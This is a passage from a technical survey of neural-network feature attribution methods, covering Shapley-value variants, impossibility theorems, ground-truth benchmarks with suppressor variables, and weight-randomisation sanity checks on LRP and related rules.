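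However, a group's score can depend on whether we form the group before or after computing Shapley values. If three people could each hold the door alone, each gets ⅓, so any two of them get ⅔ in total. If we instead treat those two as one participant before computing the values, the pair and the third person each get ½. Both scores for the pair are valid, so anyone who publishes a group score needs to say when they formed the group.

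Someone also has to find the groups among a huge number of possible ones. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) addresses a related problem, finding the smallest set of inputs that keeps the classifier's score nearly constant when the rest are random. The paper proves that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set anywhere near the smallest for every network. This is a worst-case result, and the paper's own approximate method did well on pictures of handwritten digits. But looking for the smallest set is a poor way to find copies, because the set needs only one of them. In the example with five inputs, x₁ and x₅ are enough to keep the output at 1.3, so the set would leave out the other three copies.

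### Adding up against staying constant

Completeness also conflicts with a requirement that Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret call weak dependence. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides its input space into regions and computes a single linear function within each one. The output's sensitivity to each input is constant within a region, so it seems reasonable to require constant scores there too, as weak dependence does. In their full-gradient paper, Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no method that scores only the inputs can satisfy both requirements in general.

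The proof compares the number of scores with the number of parameters. With two inputs, the function in a region is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, which takes three numbers to describe. Under weak dependence, the two scores can depend only on those three numbers, so some different linear functions must get the same scores. This step assumes that the scores vary continuously with the three numbers, since otherwise a contrived code could pack three numbers into two. Completeness, as the paper broadly defines it, requires that the output can be recovered from the scores and the input. That is impossible here because functions with the same scores can have different outputs.

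Integrated Gradients does not satisfy weak dependence. In the door example, it gives scores of (0.5, 0.5) at the input (1, 1) and (0.25, 0.75) at (1, 3), although the function is flat around both points. It can also change which input ranks higher. Srinivas and Fleuret describe a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are larger. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5) but (10, 6) at (4, 4). The output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at both points, but x₂ scores higher at (1.5, 1.5) because two-thirds of the path from zero lies in the region where the output is more sensitive to x₂.

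The conflict disappears if the network has no biases, because the weights alone then determine the output. It also disappears if the input and baseline lie in the same region. For other networks, Srinivas and Fleuret propose scoring the biases too, using an exact identity for ReLU networks:

output = sum of (input × its gradient) + sum of (bias × its gradient)

Their explanation assigns each input its plain gradient and each bias its value times its gradient. These numbers are constant within a region, and together with the input they determine the output, so they satisfy both requirements. In both door networks, however, they give zero to Ana and Ben and 1 to a bias, as basic LRP does. This accounts for the whole output but doesn't show that the output depends on the inputs.

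### When a score is no better than a guess

A loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the model's score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that for complete and linear methods, which include Integrated Gradients and SHAP, an attribution score alone is not guaranteed to answer this question better than guessing.

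Two functions of one input, x, show why. The baseline is x = 0 and the actual input is x = 1. The first function is x itself. The second rises from 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1, so it equals 1 at x = 1. Both outputs change by 1 between the baseline and the input, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in x from 1 raises the first output and lowers the second.

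The general proof extends this construction to any combination of behaviour near the input and score. The function can follow the chosen behaviour near the input, then bend farther away so that its outputs at the input and the baseline differ by the chosen score. In a model with many inputs, the function can depend on just one of them, and linearity and completeness then force that input to receive the same score.

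The theorem considers a user who starts by assuming that the model has a certain behaviour, then uses the score to decide whether it does. Specificity is the chance of a correct decision when the assumption is true, and sensitivity is the chance when it is false, both measured for the least favourable model. No decision based on the score can make the two add up to more than 1, the total from flipping a coin. The theorem assumes continuous inputs, a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood of interest, and a class of models rich enough to contain the functions constructed in the proof, which ordinary ReLU networks are. It also assumes that a method depends only on the function, the baseline and the input, so it doesn't directly cover LRP rules that break implementation invariance.

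The worst case among all the functions a network could represent may be far from what training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied simple curves and trained networks. For curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random, they prove that the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope between a quarter and a half of the time for suitable baselines. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked the methods against the effect of changing one input at a time, usually by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on the three image datasets.

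The image result is harder to interpret because each feature was a single pixel, and neighbouring pixels often carry the same information. The poor performance could be due as much to how little one pixel matters as to any fault in the methods. The comparison also favours local methods, since the questions were about small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to an input, but for larger changes it can miss a saturated input completely.

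The theorem does rule out some common inferences, because in general neither a zero nor a positive score supports a conclusion about what would happen if the input changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patients' relative risk.

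They instead propose defining the question precisely and running the model on many altered inputs. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and we want to know whether altering one feature by up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. By their formula, five random trials would detect such an effect 92 per cent of the time. For ten features that may vary together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, the number of trials rises to about 20,000. Redundancy makes it necessary to vary features together, because small changes to Ana's or Ben's push alone would never reveal that the door depends on them.

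### Credit for inputs the model never uses

Shapley values satisfy the dummy axiom in game theory, but as explanations of a model they can break it, depending on how the method fills in missing inputs. The conditional version draws values that are likely given the known inputs, while the interventional version draws them without regard to the known inputs.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference between the conditional and interventional versions with two bits that are always equal and are 1 half of the time. The model is f = x₁, so it never uses x₂. Suppose both bits are 1. Before we know either bit, the expected output is ½. In the conditional version, learning either bit raises it to 1, because the bits are equal, and learning the other then adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each bit ¼. In the interventional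 version, learning x₂ changes nothing, so x₁ gets ½ and x₂ gets zero. The conditional version therefore gives credit to an input the model never uses. It still satisfies the axiom that a player who adds nothing gets zero, because in its game x₂ adds information about the output.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is correct because a model's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. Dropping an input is an intervention on the model, so it leaves the other inputs unchanged. On this view, the approximation Lundberg and Lee used when they introduced SHAP was better than their definition, and later attempts to estimate the conditional values more accurately made the method worse.

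*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion and adds a practical objection. Suppose the conditional averages are computed directly from the training data, and no one else in the data shares any of the explained person's exact values. Any one value then identifies the person, so whichever input is added first gets all the credit. Averaged over all orders, the inputs get equal scores. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of ten features. The conditional version also gave credit to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Averaging over similar patients reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

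Supporters of the conditional version argue that the interventional one tests the model on impossible inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that Aas, Jullum and Løland took this position for risk management, where strongly correlated features can otherwise get implausibly large scores. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, likewise argues that a model's output has little practical meaning for combinations that never occurred in training. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, but Sarpong and Commey (2026) say the choice depends on the question.

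In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) also think each version suits a different purpose. They tested the versions on two tasks. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default, and each hypothetical applicant changed the highest-scoring features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when applicants chose features by their interventional scores. That result was almost inevitable, because in a linear model the interventional score is exactly the change in output from setting a feature to its average.

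The second task was to find the genes behind a simulated drug response. Chen and colleagues chose 40 of 1,000 genes as the true causes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. The conditional scores recovered more of the true genes than the interventional scores did, because they gave some credit to genes the model left out. The interventional scores also recovered more of the true genes when the researchers trained a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. A biologist can therefore handle redundancy by changing the model instead of the explanation method.

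Sharing credit with unused inputs also dilutes the scores of the other inputs. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the conditional explanation, it got credit although the model never used it, and the scores of the other features fell. The scores therefore depend on which unused features the analyst includes.

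Chen and colleagues point out that this behaviour can help an audit, because conditional scores can reveal that a model relies on substitutes for a protected attribute that its developers left out. But Sundararajan and Najmi warn that the same scores could lead an auditor to believe that a model uses the attribute directly when it does not. An auditor could distinguish these cases by reporting the interventional scores and separately measuring how well the model's inputs predict the attribute.

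*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) offers a compromise that multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input. This gives unlikely combinations of input values little weight, but the scores then add up to a change in this product instead of a change in the output. An input is certain to get zero credit only if neither the output nor the density depends on it. An unused copy of another input can therefore still get credit, because the density depends on it.

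If the inputs are independent, the two versions agree, but the scores can still mislead. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a product of independent inputs that each average zero. The expected output is zero until the last input is known, and each input comes last in equally many orderings, so all get equal credit whatever their values. If the inputs are 0.1 and 10, each gets half of the product of 1, although adding 1 to the first would raise the output by 10 and adding 1 to the second by only 0.1.

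### Inputs that a prediction does not need

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) makes a more radical criticism of Shapley values, based on a different definition of an input that doesn't contribute. It starts from sets of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. Such a set is minimal if dropping any member removes the guarantee. An input is irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set. An irrelevant input may still affect the model's output in other cases, so it isn't necessarily a dummy.

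The definition works well for the door example. Ana's push alone guarantees that the door stays shut, and so does Ben's. Each push is a minimal set by itself, so both are relevant, even though leave-one-out gives them zero. The definition therefore treats a backup that can do the whole job the same as the original.

Marques-Silva and Huang show that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant input above relevant ones. A small example comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. With their free parameter set to 1, the function is:

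| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees an output of 1, so x₂ is irrelevant. If all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 0 before we know either input, 1 once we know only x₁, 2 once we know only x₂, and 1 once we know both. Learning x₁ first raises the average by 1 and learning it second lowers the average by 1, so x₁ has a Shapley value of 0 even though it determines the output. Learning x₂ first raises the average by 2 and learning it second changes nothing, so x₂ has a Shapley value of 1 and gets all the credit despite being irrelevant.

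In response to the objection that such functions are contrived, Létoffé and colleagues say they can construct arbitrarily many yes-or-no classifiers with the same problem, as well as smooth functions whose outputs change at a limited rate. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) acknowledges two further objections, that other definitions of Shapley values exist and that counterexamples should come from complex, practical classifiers. A different definition doesn't necessarily help here, since a fixed baseline of (0, 0) gives scores of 2 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. The second objection is stronger, because proofs that such functions exist do not show how often trained networks resemble them.

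One can also accept the arithmetic but deny that it refutes anything. Shapley values explain why the output differs from the average, and x₂ = 1 does raise the average when x₁ is unknown. Relevance, as Marques-Silva and Huang define it, is about which inputs are enough to guarantee the prediction. If we instead average a quantity that is 1 when the output matches the original prediction and 0 when it doesn't, the Shapley values become ½ for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The dispute is therefore mostly about which quantity to divide among the inputs. But many users take a high score to mean that the input was necessary for the prediction, and the example shows that this reading is unsafe.

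Relevance has drawbacks as a replacement. It is a yes-or-no property, so it can't rank inputs by the size of their effect. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls irrelevance a demanding condition, because an irrelevant input must be absent from every minimal set. Finding these sets requires automated reasoning, and Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge that this computation is a weakness of the approach.

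## Experiments with features known not to contribute

A proof can show that a policy fails on some network, but not how often it fails on trained ones. Researchers can measure this by building the data or the network so that they know in advance which inputs should get no credit, then checking how much credit the policy gives them. Any credit for an input with no path to the output is wrong under every interpretation of the scores, but it is debatable whether an input should get credit if the model uses it and it carries no information about the target.

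### Photographs that cannot affect the score

Rao, Böhle and Schiele's grid test, DiFull, uses four photographs, none of which can affect another's score. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, so the test can detect methods that highlight anything resembling that class. A method's result is the share of its positive credit that falls on the correct photograph. A perfect method gets 1, and a method that spreads credit evenly gets 0.25.

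*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* applies the test to VGG19, ResNet152 and five other image classifiers. It evaluates attributions to both inputs and internal layers, because some methods normally explain only the last part of a network.

| Method | Credit to disconnected photographs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Almost none at any layer | The slopes are zero |
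| LRP, with z-plus in most convolutional layers | Almost none at any layer | No relevance crosses a missing connection |
| Occlusion | Little, but more at later layers | A patch near a border covers parts of two photographs |
| Grad-CAM | Much | Each channel has one weight for the whole grid |
| RISE | Much, on about half of the grids | Random masks cover parts of several photographs at once |

Grad-CAM multiplies each channel of a layer by the channel's average gradient and adds up the results. Applied to the final layer, it credits both photographs of the repeated class, although only one affects the score. Applied to the input, it highlights edges in all four photographs. RISE hides random parts of the picture many times and credits the pixels that were visible when the score was high, so a disconnected pixel can get credit because it was visible at the same time as a useful one.

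The same paper includes a test that looks easier, in which one ordinary network classifies the whole grid. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did poorly at the input, placing positive credit almost as often outside the correct photograph as inside it. LRP with z-plus did well at every layer. LRP with the gamma rule did poorly when γ was 0.01 or less and well when it was 0.1 or more. Rao and colleagues suggest that a rule that suppresses negative contributions carries the signs of the scores near the output back to the input, and those scores are already in the right place. The maps therefore look accurate partly because they leave out some of what the network computed. Credit outside the correct photograph isn't always an error in this test, because when a grid contained two breeds of dog, features of one dog affected the score for the other.

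LRP's good result on DiFull also depends on how the network is implemented. Rao and colleagues added two neurons to VGG19 that carry the total activation of the disconnected photographs with opposite signs, so they cancel in the next layer. The output stayed the same, but z-plus, which follows only the positive neuron, moved nearly all the relevance to photographs that cannot affect the score. Someone could deliberately add such a pair to disguise the basis of a model's decisions.

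Passing DiFull is a minimum requirement, because the test checks only whether a method credits the right photograph, not the right pixels within it.

### Planting the answer in the data

People who check a trained model usually want to find a feature that it does use, such as a hospital's watermark on X-rays. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested whether attribution methods can find such features by planting them in photographs of birds. They used pairs of easily confused species and assigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original photographs predicted the label. They altered part of every photograph with a positive label, by adding a watermark or pixel noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue. A network can do well on this task only by detecting the alteration.

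Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, and 70 per cent of them reached an accuracy above 95 per cent. For these networks, nearly all the credit should fall in the region where the alteration can occur. This applies to unaltered photographs too, because a network can recognise the negative class by the absence of a watermark. The study tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, but it did not include LRP. SHAP did best, but on average it placed only 69 per cent of the credit in a region that covered 40 per cent of the picture.

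The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent. A network must rely more on the planted feature as its accuracy rises during training, but only SHAP on watermarks consistently gave that feature more credit.

A similar experiment on beer reviews tested attention weights, which some researchers read as explanations. Zhou and colleagues changed the articles in half of each review to "a" or "the" according to the review's label, and chose those in the other half at random. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0 per cent of the attention, averaged over 11 networks. The random articles received about 12.6 per cent, although every network classified more than 97 per cent of the reviews correctly.

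If a planted feature is not the only one that predicts the label, researchers cannot assume which features the network uses. In an earlier benchmark, every photograph of a dog or a bird had a background that matched its label, and the designers expected all the credit to go to the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those pictures could classify them from the background alone or from the animal alone, so credit for the animal was not necessarily a mistake. In *AttributionLab* (2023), each picture contained one object in the centre and another at the edge, and either was enough to identify the class. The trained network was right every time when shown only the edge object, and no better than chance when shown only the central one. An answer key that listed both objects would have penalised an explanation that correctly credited only the edge object.

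Random labels remove this redundancy, but they don't guarantee that the network ignores the rest of the picture. Comparing a region with its surroundings makes it easier to detect whether someone has brightened it, so a good network may use the surroundings even though they have no relation to the label. Some of the 31 per cent of credit that SHAP placed elsewhere could therefore reflect real use of those pixels as suppressors.

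### A suppressor worked by hand

Suppose x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal the model should recover and d is unrelated noise. The function f = x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. At s = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. Gradient times input and basic LRP both give x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of −2, although x₂ alone carries no information about s.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, trace these scores to the noise. The weights are 1 and −1. Multiplying them by the signal part of the inputs gives (1, 0), and by the noise part, (2, −2). The noise cancels when the model adds up its weighted inputs, but it stays in the separate scores. If d were 100, the output would still be 1, but the scores would be (101, −100).

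The weights also depend on the noise. If x₂ were 2d instead of d, the best model would be x₁ − ½x₂. The weight of x₂ would halve, although its relation to the signal would not change.

### Learning the signal from data

Kindermans and colleagues' remedy is to estimate how the signal appears in the inputs, using a method from brain imaging. For each input, they calculate a pattern:

aᵢ = covariance of xᵢ with the output ÷ variance of the output

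The pattern is the average change in the input that goes with a rise of 1 in the output. In the example, the output is s, so the pattern is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

PatternNet runs the usual backward pass with patterns in place of weights to show which parts of the input vary with the output. PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by its pattern and uses the products to divide credit. In the example, it gives x₁ a score of 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 and x₂ a score of −1 × 0 × 1 = 0. In deep Taylor decomposition, this moves the root point from the origin to (2, 2), the values the noise alone would produce.

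A ReLU neuron's weights need to cancel noise only when the neuron is active. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate one pattern for the inputs that activate a neuron and another for the inputs that don't. Estimating the patterns for VGG16 took three to four hours on four GPUs. Each explanation then needs only one backward pass.

A test of the estimates subtracted the estimated signal from each neuron's inputs and measured how well the remainder still predicted the neuron's output. In the higher layers of VGG16, estimating the signal from the weights worked little better than using a random direction. Using the learned patterns removed much more of the information about the output. This suggests that much of the weight in real networks' neurons serves to cancel noise, as in the small example.

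The drawback is that the scores now depend on the data as well as the network. The same network and photograph could get a different explanation if the patterns came from another collection of pictures. Tests on a later benchmark showed that the explanations can also depend too little on the photograph itself.

### Benchmarks with suppressors

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) tested the methods on 8-by-8-pixel images. The signal separating the two classes appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners. A strong noise pattern, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper-left and upper-right corners. A good linear classifier uses the upper-right corner to remove noise from the upper-left one, so the upper-right pixels are suppressors.

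The experiment used 100 datasets of 1,000 pictures at each of five signal strengths. Each method's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen signal pixel higher than a randomly chosen other pixel, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a strong signal, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1, LIME and methods that shuffle one input at a time levelled off at around 0.6, and LRP and SHAP were in between. In an example map, LRP gave the lower-left corner, which contained only signal, much less credit than the upper-right corner, which contained only noise.

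The pattern methods had an advantage in this test because the benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is associated with the class, and a pattern measures the pixel's association with the output of a model that predicts the class. Wilming and colleagues noticed that these methods' maps for single pictures closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the pictures. The maps therefore showed more about how the data were made than about how the model handled a particular picture.

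Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive exact formulas for a similar problem with two inputs. Here both inputs contain noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c, and only x₁ contains the signal. The best classifier's weights are in the ratio

weight of x₂ ÷ weight of x₁ = −c × s₁ ÷ s₂

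The suppressor's weight is therefore zero only if the noise in the two inputs is uncorrelated. If both standard deviations are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, removing x₂ raises the squared error by 0.39, while removing x₁ raises it by 1.12. A removal test would then favor an explanation that gives x₂ about a third as much credit as x₁, although the pattern gives x₂ none.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the benchmarks to problems that a linear model cannot solve. They hid T-shaped and L-shaped figures in noisy pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, and generated 40,000 pictures for each version of four problems:

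- In the linear problem, the picture contains either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right.
- In the multiplicative problem, the same shapes change the strength of the background instead of adding to it.
- In the moving problem, the shape can appear anywhere, in any of four orientations.
- In the XOR problem, both shapes appear, each either lighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether they match.

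The background was independent noise, smoothed noise or a real photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a network can use pixels just outside a shape to cancel the noise inside it. Clark and colleagues compared sixteen methods on networks that classified at least 80 per cent of the pictures correctly. One measure was the share of credit that fell on the shapes. This measure doesn't penalise a method for highlighting only part of a shape, since a network may need only part.

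Smoothed backgrounds made the explanations worse in most cases. In the moving and XOR problems with smoothed noise, nearly all the methods did worse than a Laplace filter, a standard edge detector that doesn't use the network. The networks were at least 99.5 per cent accurate on these problems, so poor learning didn't cause the methods' weak results. The moving shapes stood out unusually clearly, though, because the networks needed a strong signal to learn the task, and this favours an edge detector. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear problem but worse when the shapes moved. They tended to learn the shapes of both classes, and did best of all the methods in the XOR problem, where every picture contained both shapes in fixed positions.

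Clark and colleagues mostly used each method's default settings, which may have made some methods perform worse than they could. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) develops a method for reducing credit to suppressors, and tunes the settings of every method it compares on separate pictures. It tests them on XAI-TRIS and on brain scans with artificial lesions, whose backgrounds are much closer to those in medical applications.

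### What a suppressor's score should mean

One objection to these benchmarks is that the model does use the suppressor, so an explanation that credits it is faithful to the model. Wilming and colleagues agree that the model uses it. Their 2021 paper distinguishes inputs that influence a model's decision from inputs statistically related to the target, and places suppressors only in the first group. They prefer to test explanations by statistical relation to the target because people tend to interpret highlighted inputs that way. If a method highlights a brain region in a model that predicts a disease, for example, researchers will usually discuss that region as a correlate or even a cause of the disease.

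In the example with inputs of 3 and 2, each reading gives x₂ a different score. The conditional Shapley values in the table assume that s and d are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Question | x₁ | x₂ | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does the output change if only this input changes? | 1 | −1 | Gradient |
| How far does the output fall if only this input becomes zero? | 3 | −2 | Leave-one-out, gradient times input, basic LRP |
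| How does learning this input change the expected output, on average over both orders? | 1.25 | −0.25 | Conditional Shapley values |
| How much of the signal appears in this input? | 1 | 0 | PatternAttribution |

An engineer who wants to know what happens if the second sensor fails and reads zero needs the −2, because the output would rise from 1 to 3. A doctor looking for signs of a disease needs the 0. But the 0 would mislead an auditor checking whether a protected attribute enters the calculation at all.

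*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains the −0.25 in causal terms. The signal s and the noise d both affect x₁, which makes x₁ a collider, a common effect of two causes. The two causes are unrelated, but once x₁ is known, a higher d means a lower s, because they must add up to x₁. Conditional Shapley values give x₂ credit for this induced relation. According to the paper, such relations can multiply quickly as the number of features grows.

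The stricter requirement, called the statistical association property, is that a method should highlight only features associated with the target. *cc-Shapley* also points out that judging features one at a time is difficult because several features can together carry information that none carries alone. In the XOR problem in *XAI-TRIS*, for example, each shape is lighter than the background half of the time in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Applied strictly, the property would forbid credit for any pixel, even though the shapes together completely determine the class. Clark and colleagues avoid this result by also accepting features that determine the class by construction, but this requires knowing how the data were constructed, which nobody knows for real data.

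*Feature salience* (2026) found that scores depended mainly on structural properties of the images that were unrelated to the associations the models had learned and used. Appealing to faithfulness doesn't resolve this problem, because such credit describes neither the target nor the model. The paper also argues that finding the features that matter to the target requires knowing their causal roles, which current attribution methods cannot reveal. Sarpong and Commey likewise distinguish attribution from causal effects, and say that most methods' scores become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

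### A separate right answer for each question

Higgs and colleagues tested each kind of method against an answer to its own question. They could do this because the equations of the Lorenz-63 system are known exactly. Without using their trained network, they calculated three sets of reference scores from the equations:

- the sensitivity of the true forecast to each variable, to compare with the gradient
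- that sensitivity multiplied by the variable's value, to compare with gradient times input and LRP
- the sensitivity accumulated along a path from a baseline, to compare with Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

The sizes of the scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference (excluding one version of LRP), but only 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference for a different question. The signs separated the references less clearly, agreeing with the matching one 90 to 100 per cent of the time and with the others 65 to 76 per cent. A benchmark with only one reference could therefore have given a low score to a method that accurately measures what it is designed to measure. Some of the agreement is built in, because each reference uses the same formula as the method it tests, with the true sensitivity in place of the network's.

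Z-plus was the exception, with scores that had a correlation of 0.68 with gradient times input, compared with 0.95 for the epsilon and gamma rules. Higgs and colleagues note that opposing effects often matter physically in forecasting, so a rule that drops them can distort the balance between them.

For most methods, the scores differed most from the physics in the stable regions of the system, where the network's forecasts tended to be best. Small errors grow slowly there, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities and still forecast well, just as a network given two identical thermometers can weight them in many ways and still be right. The plain gradient is the network's exact sensitivity, so where it differs from the physics, the error is in what the network learned, not in the explanation.

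## Experiments that randomise a network's weights

Benchmarks with known answers need specially built data or networks. Randising weights can test an explanation method on any trained network, even if nobody knows which inputs matter. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should change an explanation of its output. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on anything the network had learned in those weights.

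### The original test

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, in 17 steps from the output back to the input. They recomputed the explanation after each step. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed along with the weights. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps still showed sharp outlines of objects after the upper layers had become random. It produces these outlines by computing the gradient but setting negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

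For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison included signs. When it did, the maps' rank correlation with the originals fell to about zero, although the maps still looked much the same after the weights were randomised. Both methods multiply by the input, so part of the input image stays visible in the maps whatever the weights are.

### How later layers lose their influence

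Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran the test on many more propagation rules, including several versions of LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution, DeepLIFT, and guided backpropagation with two of its relatives. They used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer classifier, and based every result on 200 images. They also found a bug in the 2018 code that had kept guided backpropagation's maps identical when the early layers changed. With the bug fixed, the maps still did not depend on the last layer.

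DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation rule that passed. (The study counts basic LRP as a gradient method, because the two are equivalent in ReLU networks.) The other rules' maps stayed almost identical to the originals even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. As with z-plus, their maps also hardly changed when the rules were used to explain a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one.

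Under z-plus, each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons in the layer below, in fractions that are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose, for example, that every layer has two neurons, P and Q. P passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the P below it and 40 per cent to the Q below it. Q passes 20 per cent to the P below it and 80 per cent to the Q below it. An explanation of "cat" starts with all its relevance at P, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it at Q.

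| Layers passed | "Cat" relevance at P and Q | "Dog" relevance at P and Q | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.28, 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.376, 0.624 | 0.312, 0.688 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.340, 0.660 | 0.330, 0.670 | 0.9998 |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions. After one layer, the two explanations are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8). Each further layer replaces both with weighted averages of the previous two, which shrinks the gap between them by 60 per cent. Both therefore approach (⅓, ⅔), and their cosine similarity approaches 1.

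Each layer's fractions form a matrix with one column for each upper neuron, and passing relevance through several layers multiplies these matrices together. As the columns of the product approach the same proportions, the product approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns any starting relevance into the same pattern multiplied by a single number. In the example, starting with 3 at P and −1 at Q would eventually give ⅔ and 4⁄3, while starting with −3 and 1 would give −⅔ and −4⁄3. The later layers can then change only the size and sign of the map, and software usually removes differences in size when it rescales maps for display. Sixt and colleagues did find that randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a whole map.

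They prove that a product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is all zeros and no two columns are orthogonal. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only when the corresponding upper neurons share no lower neuron. The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so they also simulated random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. The products of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications their columns were the same up to rounding error.

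Convolutional layers converge more slowly because each neuron connects only to a small patch of the layer below and distant neurons share no inputs. The upper layers can therefore still affect how much relevance each region of the picture receives, even after they no longer affect the details within it.

Sixt and colleagues measured this in trained networks by replacing the relevance at an upper layer with two different sets of random numbers, passing both sets backward and tracking their cosine similarity, which they call cosine similarity convergence. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly every rule except basic LRP and DeepLIFT. With z-plus, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

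### Which rules converge

The proof covers only rules whose fractions are never negative. For the others, the evidence comes from experiments.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Z-plus, and deep Taylor decomposition built on it | Converges, by the theorem |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | Converged in the experiments |
| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = −4 | Converged less on VGG-16 but considerably on ResNet-50, with noisy maps |
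| PatternAttribution | Converged in the experiments, more slowly |
| Composite LRP | Converged in the convolutional layers but not in the final dense layers |
| Basic LRP | Did not converge |
| DeepLIFT | Did not converge |

Basic LRP can stay sensitive to the later layers because it allows negative fractions. In the network worked by hand earlier, h₁ passes ⅓ of its relevance to x₁ under both the basic rule and z-plus. The neuron h₂ passes all of its relevance to x₁ under z-plus, but three times its relevance under the basic rule, which offsets the excess with a negative share for x₂. Moving one unit of relevance from h₁ to h₂ therefore raises x₁'s score by ⅔ under z-plus and by 2⅔ under the basic rule. Over many layers, z-plus keeps shrinking such differences, while the basic rule can magnify them. This magnification also makes the basic rule's maps noisy, so there is a trade-off between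 stability and sensitivity to the later layers.

DeepLIFT keeps separate totals for positive and negative relevance, but a negative weight moves relevance from one total to the other. When Sixt and colleagues blocked this exchange, DeepLIFT converged as well.

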